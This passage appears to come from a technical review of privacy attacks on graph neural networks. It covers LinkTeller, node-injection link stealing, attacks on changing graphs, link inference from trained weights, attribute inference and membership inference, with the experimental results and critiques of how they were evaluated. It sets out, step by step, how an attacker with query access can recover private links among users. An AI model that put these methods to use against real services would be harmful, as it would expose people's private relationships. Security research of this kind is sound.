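| Twitch-DE | 0.32% | 81.2% | 77.2% | 0.0% |
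| Twitch-FR | 0.53% | 84.1% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| Twitch-ENGB | 0.15% | 67.9% | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Twitch-PTBR | 1.6% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| PPI | 0.20% | 89.5% | 91.9% | 0.3% |
| Flickr | 0.01% | about 34% | about 32% | 0.0% |

The precision of random guessing equals the share of node pairs that are linked, which is about one in 230 on Twitch-RU. On the same dataset, more than two-thirds of the pairs that LinkTeller flags are real links.

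LinkTeller is weakest on Flickr, though it still does thousands of times better than guessing. A sample of 500 Flickr nodes contains only about 12 links, so a few more right or wrong guesses change the result a lot, and precision had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that the GCN never learned Flickr's sparse structure well, which left less influence to measure. Precision was 51% among nodes with few links and 18% among nodes with many.

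The zeros for posterior similarity on Twitch are less informative than they look, because that model has only two classes and correlation distance works poorly with so few. A different distance measure might have done better. PPI and Flickr are fairer tests, with 121 labels and seven classes, but similarity found almost no links there either. Its AUC on PPI was 0.64, so linked proteins have somewhat more similar posteriors than unlinked ones, but the difference is far too small to pick out the one pair in 500 that is linked.

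### The same comparison on training graphs

Wu and colleagues also compared the attacks in the transductive setting, on the three citation networks that He and colleagues had used. Here they followed the earlier test design, which has equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. The attacker labels exactly half of the pairs as linked, so precision and recall are equal.

| Dataset | LinkTeller | Posterior similarity | Feature similarity |
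|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.5% | 86.7% | 73.6% |
| Citeseer | 99.7% | 90.1% | 80.9% |
| Pubmed | 99.7% | 78.8% | 82.4% |

Posterior similarity now recovers most of the links, and LinkTeller recovers nearly all of them. Random guessing would score 50% in this test, so these percentages can't be compared with those for the unseen graphs. AUC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of linked pairs. Posterior similarity had an AUC of 0.93 on Cora and 0.64 on PPI, while LinkTeller scored 1.00 on both.

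Wu and colleagues conclude that the inductive setting is harder to attack, which is plausible. In the transductive setting, the model is trained on the graph under attack, and in a citation network this tends to give linked papers similar posteriors. In the inductive setting, the model has not been trained on that graph, so its posteriors may follow the links less closely.

However, the experiments changed the datasets along with the setting. Ranking pairs by the similarity of their raw features gives an AUC of 0.81 on Cora and 0.48 on PPI, slightly worse than chance. Linked papers in Cora tend to use the same words, but linked proteins in PPI have no more similar features than unlinked ones. Comparing posteriors would probably have worked poorly on PPI even if the model had trained on the whole graph. Separating the effect of the setting from that of the dataset would require running the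 same attack on the same graph in both settings, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

LinkTeller also needs more access than the similarity attack. To run it on Cora, the attacker needs a service that accepts altered features for training nodes and recomputes every posterior. Some of LinkTeller's advantage in the transductive test therefore comes from this extra access. If callers can send only identifiers and can't change the stored features, only the similarity attack works of the two.

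*Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still tests for link inference by measuring the similarity between posteriors, using Manhattan and Euclidean distances. Finding little leakage on such a test would be weak evidence that a service like Alice's is safe, because on PPI the posteriors appeared to leak almost nothing until the attacker started changing features.

### Links that the model never trained on

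The links that LinkTeller found on Twitch, PPI and Flickr were absent from training, so the model's weights can't have memorised them. The leak occurs when Alice's service combines Bob's features with her stored links to answer a query. Deleting the training graph afterwards would not prevent it, and neither would protecting only the training process. (When Wu and colleagues tested adding noise to the links as a defence, they added it to both the training graph and the graph used for queries.)

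Preventing overfitting is unlikely to help much either. The theorem holds for any weights, and if a model makes useful predictions from a node's neighbours, its output has to depend on those neighbours' features. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the Flickr model performed poorly and leaked the least.

An inductive model over a stored graph therefore exposes links formed after training. In Wu and colleagues' setting, Alice always has an up-to-date view of the graph, so a friendship two users form today can affect the posteriors Bob receives the same day.

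LinkTeller works because the caller controls the features, while the service holds the links and computes a new answer each time. The same model would reveal much less in other arrangements. If Bob had to send the links himself, changing a feature would only show him the effect of links he had supplied. If the service returned stored predictions, as Neptune ML does in transductive mode, his changes would not affect the answers.

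### Where the attack weakens

Bob has to guess the density, and Wu and colleagues tested guesses from a quarter of the true value to four times as high.

| Guessed density | Twitch-RU, precision | Twitch-RU, recall | PPI, precision | PPI, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of true | 95.1% | 26.0% | 99.5% | 25.9% |
| Half of true | 87.9% | 48.1% | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| True | 71.8% | 78.5% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
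| Twice true | 43.5% | 95.0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Four times true | 22.5% | 98.1% | 24.5% | 100% |

A wrong guess at the graph's density changes how many pairs the attacker flags but not how they are ranked. An attacker who flags only a quarter as many pairs as there are links can't find much more than a quarter of them, and one who flags four times too many can't have a precision much above 25%. On PPI, LinkTeller comes close to both limits. An attacker who wants a short list of near-certain links can guess low. Wu and colleagues also suggest ways to improve the guess, such as measuring the density of a similar public graph, or starting low and raising the guess until a link the attacker already knows about appears.

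The attack is less accurate against deeper models. With a third layer, nodes three links apart can influence each other, so many more unlinked pairs can be mistaken for linked ones. On Twitch-RU, precision fell from 71.8% to 45.7% and recall from 78.5% to 50.0%. On Twitch-DE, both fell from around 80% to just over 30%. Wu and colleagues say that performance "only drops a little", which is fair for the AUC (still 0.96 on Twitch-RU and 0.92 on Twitch-DE) but not for precision or recall.

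Adding a third layer raised the GCN's F1 score for detecting explicit language on four of the five Twitch networks, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 on Twitch-DE. An operator might therefore reduce this leak with little loss in classification performance by choosing a deeper model, but half of the links on Twitch-RU would still be exposed. Wu and colleagues did not test GCNs with more than three layers, because such models tend to classify poorly.

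LinkTeller did much worse against graph attention networks, with precision and recall of about 13% on PPI and 6% on Flickr. These models had three layers, so depth may explain part of the drop. Attention also complicates the measurement, because changing a node's features changes both the message its neighbours receive and the attention weight on that message. Wu and colleagues think an influence calculation designed for attention would work better.

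According to the LinkTeller paper, the attack also can't handle models that randomly sample neighbours, as GraphSAGE does, presumably because the noise hides the small change that the attacker is looking for. Averaging many answers might recover that change, but it would take more queries. Some services, such as Neptune ML, let callers turn the randomness off.

The attack is also harder if the service returns only the predicted class, because a small change to one node's features will rarely change another node's class. Wu and colleagues leave open how to adapt the attack to this case. Bob loses accuracy if he controls only some of the features, and how much he loses depends on how important the others are.

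The repeated queries may be the attack's biggest practical weakness. An ordinary user has little reason to submit the same 500 nodes hundreds of times, with one node slightly changed each time. Wu and colleagues accept that an operator watching for this pattern could easily detect it.

LinkTeller treats every difference between two answers as an effect of the feature Bob changed. This is reasonable if the graph doesn't change between queries. Song and colleagues found that earlier attacks reached an F1 score of only about 0.2 on graphs that do change.

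## Inferring links when users can add nodes to a live graph

LinkTeller requires an attacker who can send altered features for hundreds of nodes, which few services would allow. On a live service, ordinary users can change the graph through normal use. Opening an account adds a node, sending a payment or a friend request adds a link, and editing a profile changes a node's features. An inductive model that always reads the latest graph uses these changes in its next predictions, so a user can write to the graph as well as read from it. Song and colleagues point out that when a company converts a relational database into a graph, anyone who can cause a new row to appear can also add a node.

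This doesn't work against a caller-supplied graph, or against stored predictions until the operator refreshes them.

### Attaching one node to the victim

Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues (2023), in *Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*, describe an attack, NILS for short, that needs only one new node per victim. The service accepts two kinds of request. A prediction query contains a node's identifier and returns its posterior, and a "connect query" adds a new node, with features the caller chooses, and links it to an existing node. The attacker knows the identifiers but none of the links. To find the victim's neighbours among a set of candidates, the attacker:

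1. queries every candidate and records the posteriors
2. chooses features for a new node and connects it to the victim
3. queries every candidate again
4. adds up the absolute changes in each candidate's class probabilities, and flags the candidates whose total exceeds a cut-off

Like LinkTeller, NILS measures influence, but the influence comes from a node that did not exist before and reaches the candidates through the victim.

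The chain p–q–r shows why adding a node helps. With features 3, 1 and 1 and two averaging layers, LinkTeller ranked the unlinked pair p–r above the linked pair q–r. If the attacker instead connects p to a new node with feature 0, q's output falls from 1.56 to 1.33 and r's stays at 1.33. If the attacker connects r to the new node instead, q's output falls from 1.56 to 1.44 and p's doesn't change. The tests correctly show that q is linked to both p and r, and that p and r aren't linked to each other.

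### What the new node should look like

Zari and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN, testing several ways to choose the new node's features. They used the same Twitch and Flickr data as Wu and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores.

| New node's features | Needs other nodes' features? | Twitch-FR | Twitch-RU | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value of each feature among candidates in other classes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
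| All ones | No | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Copy of the candidate most confidently placed in another class | Yes | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the victim | Yes | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Copy of the victim plus a small number | Yes | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| All zeros | No | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, with no new node | Yes | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The all-ones result is the most worrying for an operator, because it is within 0.01 of the best score on every dataset and the attacker does not need to know anyone's features. However, a node with every feature set to one may look strange. If the features recorded which games a streamer plays, the new account would be recorded as playing all of them. Copying the victim is less conspicuous but less effective, because a node that resembles its surroundings changes the averages less. In the chain example, a new node with feature 1 would have no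 effect if the attacker connected it to r, whose average is already 1.

These scores are a best case because Zari and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and reported results for the one with the highest F1, which an attacker could not identify without already knowing the links. They suggest that a real attacker could estimate the graph's density and flag the corresponding number of candidates. For LinkTeller, the comparison uses the precision and recall that Wu and colleagues published, which they obtained using a rounded value of the true density. But tuning probably explains little of the gap, since none of the density guesses that Wu and colleagues tried on Twitch-RU gives LinkTeller an F1 above about 0.75.

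Adding a node made little difference on the citation networks, where LinkTeller was already close to perfect. NILS had precision and recall between 97% and 100% on them, and scored slightly below LinkTeller on Citeseer.

### How the extra link filters out distant nodes

NILS is less accurate against deeper models, which Zari and colleagues attribute to dilution: each node combines information from a larger neighbourhood, so the new node has less effect. A more specific explanation is distance. The new node is one link farther from every candidate than the victim is, so in a two-layer model its features can reach the victim's direct neighbours but not their neighbours. A third layer lets them reach those nodes too, and the attacker then has to distinguish direct neighbours from neighbours of neighbours, as LinkTeller must with only two layers.

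The scores fit this explanation well:

| Attack and model | Twitch-FR, precision | Twitch-FR, recall | Twitch-RU, precision | Twitch-RU, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILS, two layers | 99.1% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 98.3% |
| NILS, three layers | 85.1% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| LinkTeller, two layers | 84.1% | 78.2% | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| LinkTeller, three layers | 50.1% | 46.6% | 45.7% | 50.0% |

NILS against three layers performs about as well as LinkTeller against two.

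The filter isn't perfect in a standard GCN, because connecting a node to the victim also raises the victim's neighbour count, which changes the weight of the victim's features at other nodes. This effect reaches one link farther than the new node's features do. It may explain why setting those features to all zeros works so badly, since a node with all-zero features can affect a GCN only through neighbour counts.

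### When users can query only their own nodes

NILS works only if the attacker can see the candidates' posteriors. A bank, for example, would not normally show one customer the fraud scores of 500 others. A service that lets users see predictions only for their own nodes would block NILS, LinkTeller and the similarity attacks of He and colleagues.

Song and colleagues designed their attacks for a service that doesn't let the attacker query the two nodes whose link is being inferred. In their example, a provider in a healthcare network wants to know whether a patient also sees another provider. This provider can register new patients, book their appointments and see the model's predictions for them, but can't query the original patient or the other provider.

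To test whether a victim and a candidate are linked, the attacker creates three nodes: a receiver linked to the victim, and a source and an anchor linked to the candidate. The attacker queries only its own nodes, the receiver and the anchor, before and after multiplying the source's features by $1+\alpha$. If the victim and the candidate are linked, the change travels three links to the receiver, from source to candidate to victim to receiver. If they only share a neighbour, it travels four links.

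The size of the receiver's response is not enough on its own, because it also depends on how much weight each node gives its neighbours. This matters most for graph attention networks, which learn those weights. If the candidate pays little attention to the source, almost nothing gets through, even when the victim and candidate are linked. The anchor corrects for this. It is always two links from the source, so its response shows how much of the change got past the candidate. The magnitude-based attack divides one response by the other:

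$$\text{score} = \frac{I(\text{source} \to \text{receiver})}{I(\text{source} \to \text{anchor})}$$

$I$ is the size of the change in a node's posterior. If the candidate weighted the source one-fifth as heavily, both responses would shrink by roughly the same factor and the score would barely change. The correction is partial because the score still depends on how heavily the victim weights the candidate.

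Song and colleagues tested the attack on Flickr, five Twitch networks and LastFM, a social network of music listeners. They used four-layer versions of the GCN, GraphSAGE, the graph attention network and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' values instead of averaging them. When nobody else changed the graph, the magnitude-based attack's F1 was always at least 0.8 and often above 0.9. LinkTeller, which they allowed to query and alter every node, scored above 0.8 against GCNs but only about 0.5 against graph attention networks. Similarity attacks scored about 0.2.

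Restricting each user to their own predictions doesn't protect the links, because those predictions still depend on other people's nodes. Limiting who can form links may help more. NILS and the attacks by Song and colleagues both assume that the service creates every link the attacker requests. On a social network, the other person usually has to accept a link, and Song and colleagues' attacks need links to the victim and every candidate. A payment network offers less protection, because people can often receive money without agreeing first.

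### Two-layer models

Song and colleagues chose deep models partly because their attack requires at least three layers. With fewer, a change to the source's features can't reach the receiver. Many GNNs have only two layers, so the magnitude-based attack, as designed, would not work against them.

However, it doesn't rule out every attack of this kind. Song and colleagues criticise an earlier method, the Infiltration Inference Attack of Meng and colleagues, for testing nodes three links apart in two-layer models, where they say the influence would always be zero. That is true of layers that take a plain average, but not of the GCN that Kipf and Welling introduced, which also scales each neighbour's features by that neighbour's own neighbour count. For example, suppose a receiver is linked to a victim, who is linked to a candidate, and the candidate has feature 1 while the others have 0. If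 we leave out the trained weights and the nonlinear function, the receiver's output after two layers is 0.167. When the attacker links a new node with feature 0 to the candidate, the candidate's neighbour count (counting itself) rises from 2 to 3 and the receiver's output falls to 0.136. Without the link between victim and candidate, the output would not change. In this idealised case the attacker gets a clearer test than the deeper models allow, because a candidate who only shares a neighbour with the victim has no effect on the receiver.

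### When other people change the graph too

All of these attacks compare predictions from before and after the attacker makes a change, and attribute the difference to that change. On a busy service, other users open accounts and edit profiles in the meantime, so a large change in the receiver's posterior may have nothing to do with the source.

Song and colleagues' direction-based attack uses the same three nodes but compares how the class probabilities of the receiver and the anchor change. Suppose the anchor's three probabilities change by +0.04, −0.03 and −0.01, and the receiver's by +0.02, −0.015 and −0.005. The receiver's changes are half as large but in the same proportions, which suggests that the same events affected both nodes. Other people's activity disrupts this comparison less, because it tends to affect nearby nodes in similar ways.

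One comparison reveals little if the model has only two classes. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so one always rises by as much as the other falls, and the only possible patterns are "up" and "down". Repeating the measurement helps, so in the version for changing graphs, the attacker makes up to 15 queries, joins each node's changes into one list and compares the lists.

To simulate a busy service, Song and colleagues randomly varied every node's features by up to 2% and added nodes and links around the victim, at a rate of 20%. The attacker doubled the source's features. The direction-based attack had these F1 scores:

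| Graph | GCN | GraphSAGE | Graph attention network | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Twitch-EN | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Song and colleagues summarise this as "up to 0.8", against about 0.2 for earlier methods. The advantage is real, but 0.8 is near the top of the range. The scores also use whichever distance measure worked best for each model and graph. Against the GCN on LastFM, for example, cosine distance scored 0.85 and Euclidean distance only 0.49.

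The figure for earlier methods also seems to depend on how much the graph changes around the victim. Song and colleagues also used weekly snapshots of two real graphs, one of flights between airports and one of emergency contacts at the lending company Finvolution. The magnitude-based attacks, including LinkTeller, at first seemed to work well on these graphs, but they did poorly when the test focused on nodes whose surroundings had changed. An attacker may not need the more elaborate method if the graph is changing little at the time, or if little is changing near the victim.

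### Choosing a cut-off without knowing the answer

Most of Song and colleagues' F1 scores also depend on information a real attacker would lack, because the researchers flag as many candidates as the victim has links. Unlike Zari and colleagues, they also tested score cut-offs that an attacker could set. An attacker who knows none of the victim's other links can use the score of their own node, which they know is linked to the victim. One who knows some of the victim's links can use the lowest score among them.

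For the GCN on LastFM, the results were:

| Victim's links known to attacker | Static graph, precision | Static graph, recall | Changing graph, precision | Changing graph, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 61% | 62% | 58% |
| 20% | 99% | 65% | 63% | 67% |
| 50% | 99% | 84% | 58% | 84% |

When the attacker knew the true number of links, precision and recall were both about 98% on the static graph, which nobody else was changing. Without that number, the attacker still found about three-fifths of the static graph's links, with almost no false alarms. On the changing graph, nearly two in five of the flagged links were wrong.

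### Randomly chosen unlinked pairs

Song and colleagues argue that testing on randomly chosen unlinked pairs makes link inference look easier than it is, because most of those pairs are far apart in the graph. It is harder to distinguish linked pairs from unlinked pairs that share a neighbour.

Song and colleagues therefore took 100 victims per graph and tested each against all its direct neighbours and all other nodes two links away. Performance fell most for similarity attacks. Against GCNs, the no-knowledge attack by He and colleagues had an AUC of between 0.57 and 0.76 on Flickr and the Twitch networks, but still reached 0.91 on LastFM, where the model predicts nationality and friends presumably often come from the same country.

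The objection affects earlier results to different degrees:

- It applies most directly to the AUC scores of He and colleagues, who matched the real links with an equal number of random unlinked pairs. It also applies to LinkTeller's scores of over 99% on citation networks, which came from the same design.
- LinkTeller's results on Twitch, PPI and Flickr, and NILS's on Twitch and Flickr, come from samples of 500 nodes, mostly drawn at random. These tests keep linked pairs as rare as they really are, so the precision is a fair estimate for someone searching among random strangers. It may be too optimistic for someone investigating a circle of friends.
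- NILS may hold up better than LinkTeller against two-layer models, because the new node's features can't reach nodes two links from the victim. Song and colleagues did not test it.

Song and colleagues' own test is easier in some respects, however. LinkTeller's F1 was above 0.8 against their four-layer GCNs, but Wu and colleagues' results for a three-layer GCN on Twitch-RU work out to only 0.48. A harder test against a deeper model should have produced a lower score. The difference may be partly because Song and colleagues supply the number of links for each victim separately, while Wu and colleagues use one density for the whole sample. The new test also leaves out nodes three and four links away, which can still influence the victim in a four-layer model. Song and colleagues reason that those nodes are easier to rule out. Individually they probably are, but there can be so many more of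 them that even with a low false-positive rate, false links could outnumber real ones. A real attacker also doesn't know in advance which nodes are within two links of the victim.

### How an operator might notice or blunt the attack

Song and colleagues checked whether the attacker's nodes stood out, using three tools that explain a GNN's predictions. The nodes ranked among the five strongest influences on a victim's prediction only 1% to 5% of the time. The feature changes are easier to spot because an effective attack usually requires larger changes than occur naturally. An account that doubles all its values is unusual when others vary by 2%. Spreading the change over several accounts might hide it, but Song and colleagues leave that to future work.

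Random neighbour sampling also interferes with the attacks. The magnitude-based attack fails unless the model samples the attacker's nodes both before and after the change, which the attacker can't control. The direction-based attack is harder to stop. It still worked when the model ignored the attacker's nodes altogether, because the attacker could use other people's activity as the signal. It became less accurate as the model sampled fewer neighbours, since the receiver and the anchor then had fewer sources in common. (Adding noise to the links weakens both NILS and Song and colleagues' attacks, at some cost in accuracy.)

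Later studies have mostly given attackers more access or used injection for other purposes. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who can query any node without limit. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes an attack that connects a new node to a victim, but uses it only to infer the victim's label. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) studies attackers who inject nodes to cause errors.

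## Inferring training links when the caller supplies the graph

LinkTeller and the node injection attacks don't work if callers have to send the graph with each query, because the service has no stored links to expose. In the four-node example, a caller who sends b alone gets 0 whether or not the training graph linked a to b.

Comparing outputs also becomes much less useful. With the stored graph, the linked nodes a and b had identical outputs. When each node is sent alone, the model returns 1 for a and 0 for b, the largest difference in the example, but it returns 0 for both b and d, which are not linked. A training link can now affect an output only through the weights the model learned in training.

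### How a link can affect the weights

The averaging layer in the example has a fixed weight of 1, so it can't reveal anything about its training graph. Suppose instead that the operator trains the weight on a single labelled node, a, with a target output of 1. If the training graph links a to b, a's average is 0.5 and training sets the weight to 2. Without the link, a's average is 1 and the weight is 1. A caller who sends only c, whose feature is 0.5, then receives 1 if the training graph contained the link and 0.5 if it didn't, even though c has no links.

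The link affects the trained weight, but it is hard to infer from that weight. Linking a to d instead of b would also give a weight of 2, because b and d have the same feature. The attacker would need to know almost everything else about the training data to tell which link was present. A real GNN has many more weights and can retain more about its graph, but every weight also depends on all the other links.

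A stored graph, by contrast, can leak through an untrained model. In *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024) ranked pairs of nodes by the similarity of their representations (the list of 128 numbers the GNN computes for each node), using two-layer GCNs before and after training. The table gives AUC scores.

| Graph | Similarity of raw features | GCN with random weights | Trained GCN |
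|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.803 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Squirrel | 0.462 | 0.873 | 0.794 |
| Actor | 0.447 | 0.871 | 0.785 |

On Squirrel and Actor, the features of linked nodes are no more similar than those of unlinked nodes, yet the untrained model exposes many of the links. Message passing mixes each node's features into its neighbours' representations, and random weights preserve much of the resulting similarity.

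Wu, Fang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simplified GNN with no nonlinear function. They assume a sparse random graph of $n$ nodes whose features are independent of the links, with enough features per node. With high probability, some cut-off then catches every link with a false positive rate of at most

$$\frac{(C\log n)^{2L}}{n}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant. The rate shrinks as the graph grows. However, there are about $n^2/2$ unlinked pairs, so the bound still allows false alarms to outnumber real links. In dense graphs made up of a few groups, they prove that the attack can't avoid substantial errors, and it may reveal only which nodes belong to the same group.

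None of this applies when the caller supplies the graph. A model with random weights can't reveal anyone else's links, because it has never processed them.

### The ten attacks

Wu and colleagues, a different team from LinkTeller's, studied this harder case in 2024. Their attacker wants to know whether the training graph linked two nodes, $u$ and $v$. The attacker has both nodes' features, which in a social network might come from public profiles, and queries the model about each node separately. There are three kinds of query:

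- A 0-hop query contains the node alone, with a link to itself because the model expects a graph.
- A 1-hop query adds the node's direct neighbours.
- A 2-hop query adds the neighbours' neighbours as well.

For the last two queries, the attacker knows all the surrounding links except the one in question, and builds the subgraph without it. Few people would know every link around two nodes but not whether the two are linked, so the 0-hop query is more realistic.

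As in the shadow attack by He and colleagues, the attacker trains a practice GNN on a shadow dataset and uses its posteriors to train a small neural network that distinguishes linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. But here the attacker leaves the link in question out of every query to both the practice GNN and the target.

The ten attacks differ in what the network receives. Three use only the posteriors, from 0-hop, 1-hop or 2-hop queries. Three more add the two nodes' features, multiplied entry by entry. Another two, which need 1-hop or 2-hop queries, combine the posteriors with three neighbourhood measures: the number of neighbours the nodes share, that number as a fraction of all their neighbours, and the product of their neighbour counts. The final two use posteriors, features and neighbourhood measures.

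### Results on six datasets

Wu and colleagues used three citation networks (Cora, Pubmed and DBLP), two Amazon graphs (photo equipment and computers) that link products bought together, and a social network from LastFM. They split each graph in half, discarded the links between the halves, and gave one half to the target's owner and the other to the attacker. Their baselines were ordinary link prediction methods that used the features, the neighbourhood measures or both, but no posteriors.

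The table shows AUC scores for a GraphSAGE target and a GraphSAGE shadow model. It omits the four attacks with 2-hop queries, whose scores were all within 0.024 of those of their 1-hop equivalents.

| What the attacker uses | Cora | Pubmed | DBLP | Photo | Computers | LastFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.692 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.798 |
| Neighbourhood measures only | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.787 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.786 |
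| Features and measures | 0.769 | 0.889 | 0.804 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.866 |
| 0-hop posteriors | 0.859 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.877 | 0.817 | 0.850 |
| 1-hop posteriors | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.869 |
| 0-hop posteriors, features | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.834 | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.883 |
| 1-hop posteriors, features | 0.876 | 0.895 | 0.873 | 0.916 | 0.890 | 0.909 |
| 1-hop posteriors, measures | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.967 | 0.955 | 0.919 |
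| 1-hop posteriors, features, measures | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.941 | 0.929 |

For an attacker who knows nothing about the graph's structure, adding 0-hop posteriors to the features helps most on DBLP, where it raises the AUC by 14.2 percentage points, from 0.692 to 0.834. The paper highlights this figure, but the average gain over the six datasets is 8.3 points, and the gain on Pubmed is only 1.3. 0-hop posteriors alone do worse than features alone on Pubmed and slightly worse on Computers.

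When the attacker also knows the surrounding links, the best attack beats the best baseline by 6.5 points on average, ranging from 2.4 on Computers to 12.5 on DBLP. (The text of the paper also gives an average of 7.23 points, but its table of results works out to 6.5.)

The attacker can use a shadow dataset much smaller than half of the graph. With a fifth of the shadow nodes, the AUC of the 1-hop posterior attack stayed within 0.04 of its original value on every dataset. With a tenth, it fell from 0.869 to 0.727 on LastFM but by much less on the other datasets. Like He and colleagues, the 2024 team tested on equal numbers of linked pairs and random unlinked pairs, so these scores are also a poor guide to how many false alarms a search of the whole graph would produce.

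### Does the model reveal its training links?

Wu and colleagues show that access to an inductive GNN helps an attacker guess links. They conclude that these models leak information about their training links, but the help could come from something other than those links, because the posteriors give the attacker several advantages that the baselines lack.

One thing a 0-hop posterior gives the attacker is knowledge of the classes. The posterior depends only on the weights and on features the attacker already has, but the model condenses those features into a few class probabilities. Because of homophily, nodes that probably share a class are more likely to be linked. The link prediction baselines don't use class labels, but the attacker's shadow dataset includes them, so the attacker could train a classifier without querying the target.

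With 1-hop queries, the posteriors also reflect the features of the neighbours, which the attacker supplied. The baselines use only the features of $u$ and $v$, although an attacker could average the neighbours' features without the model.

The strongest baseline also seems poorly built. Adding features to the neighbourhood measures shouldn't hurt, but it lowered the baseline's AUC on three datasets, for example from 0.930 to 0.878 on Photo. The baseline's network reduces the three measures to a single number before combining them with the features, whereas the network in the corresponding attack keeps four numbers. Some of the apparent leak may therefore come from the attack's better-designed classifier.

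Other results in the paper suggest that similarity between classes does much of the work:

- Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, lowered the AUC of the posterior-only attacks by at most 5.8 points.
- An attack trained on Amazon's photo products scored 0.856 on Cora, about the same as the 0.854 it scored when trained on Cora's own shadow half. Whatever it learned from shopping data must be fairly general, such as that linked nodes tend to have similar posteriors.
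- On DBLP, where the attacks gained most, the links contributed little to the model. GraphSAGE classified 73.9% of nodes correctly, and an ordinary neural network that ignored the links managed 72.6%.
- The attack on DBLP remained effective even when the researchers added enough noise to the training links to reduce the model's accuracy.

Class similarity helps an attacker only if they know whether linked nodes tend to share a class. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) reports that ranking pairs by their predicted labels gives an AUC of 0.70 on Cora but only 0.15 on Texas, a small network of web pages in which linked pages usually belong to different classes. An attacker who knew this could reverse the ranking on Texas and get an AUC of 0.85, again without the model having memorized individual links.

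The best evidence that the model memorized particular links comes from what Wu and colleagues call "surprising" links, which the 1-hop posterior attack finds and a baseline misses. These links were more common among the tenth of links whose endpoints had the least similar features. Wu and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the model's memorization of them. That is possible, but a baseline that relies on similar features will miss links between dissimilar nodes, and almost any other method would find some of them.

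The paper does not report two tests that would help show whether the attack succeeds because the model memorized its training links. The researchers held back a fifth of the target's nodes from training to measure accuracy, and they could have run the same attack on the links among those nodes. If it worked equally well there, memorization would not explain its success. They could also have sent the target's nodes to the shadow model, which had never seen the target's links, and checked whether its posteriors were just as useful.

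*Lethe* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the parameters. It tests whether an attacker can still detect a link after the operator has tried to remove its influence from the model. The attacker has the rest of the graph but not the deleted links, so any trace of them has to come from the weights. Ideally, the model would be indistinguishable from one retrained without those links. *Lethe* treats an attack AUC of 0.5 as success, but the attack's AUC against the retrained model would be a safer reference, because a deleted link may still join two similar nodes, and an attacker could then score above 0.5 against a model that never trained on it.

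Retraining the model without a link should stop the link from leaking if the weights have memorised it, but will do little if the attacker is inferring the link from the similarity of its two nodes, because the model will still place both nodes in the same class.

### Inferring missing features

The same problem arises when an attacker tries to recover a node's hidden features, such as a person's age, instead of its links. Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, hid a sensitive feature of 100 training nodes and tried to recover it with and without access to a two-layer GCN. Without the model, the attacker either guessed at random or estimated each missing value from the node's neighbours. With the model, the attacker started from the same guesses, queried the model with the completed nodes and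 their links, and kept the guess that gave the most confident prediction. The attacker then guessed again for the remaining nodes, repeating the process until every value was filled in. The attacker knew either none or half of the sensitive values, and could use the real links or build a substitute graph by linking nodes with similar features.

For yes-or-no features, an attacker who knew no sensitive values did up to 4% better without the model, and a separate attack using a shadow model did no better than chance. But when the attacker knew half of the sensitive values, querying the model improved inference on Cora by 21%. For numerical features on Pubmed, the method that combined neighbour estimates with queries had the lowest error throughout. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that black-box access generally reveals no more than ordinary methods for estimating missing values, which fits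 most of their results but not these two. Their comparison is cleaner than the one for links because it runs the same guessing method with and without the model. It still can't rule out a stronger attack, because a model can be just as confident about a node with the wrong age, so high confidence is only a rough sign that a guess is correct.

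## Membership inference and the edges available at query time

Whether a person's node was in the training data can be sensitive even if everything else about that person is public. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* gives the example of a social network that trains a mental-health classifier on users it has privately flagged as vulnerable. Anyone who learns that a user was in the training set also learns that the network flagged them.

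### What membership means in each setting

In the inductive setting, the members are the nodes in the training graph, and every other node is a non-member.

In the transductive setting, every node is present during training and helps to set the weights, whether or not it has a label. Membership inference therefore concerns whether the operator trained on a node's label, which *Graph Transductive Defense* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls label membership. This can still be worth hiding. In a fraud model, for example, it may reveal which accounts investigators have reviewed.

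Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, chose the inductive setting because unlabelled nodes also influence the model, and they consider those nodes sensitive too. They add that an attacker who wants an unlabelled node's label can query the model for a prediction, which isn't membership inference. Niu and colleagues chose the transductive setting because they consider it more common in practice and less studied.

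### Leakage from models that generalise well

Membership attacks usually exploit overfitting. A model that has memorised its training data tends to be more confident about that data than about new data, so high confidence suggests membership. In 2021, Olatunji and colleagues found that a GNN can leak membership even when it has not overfitted.

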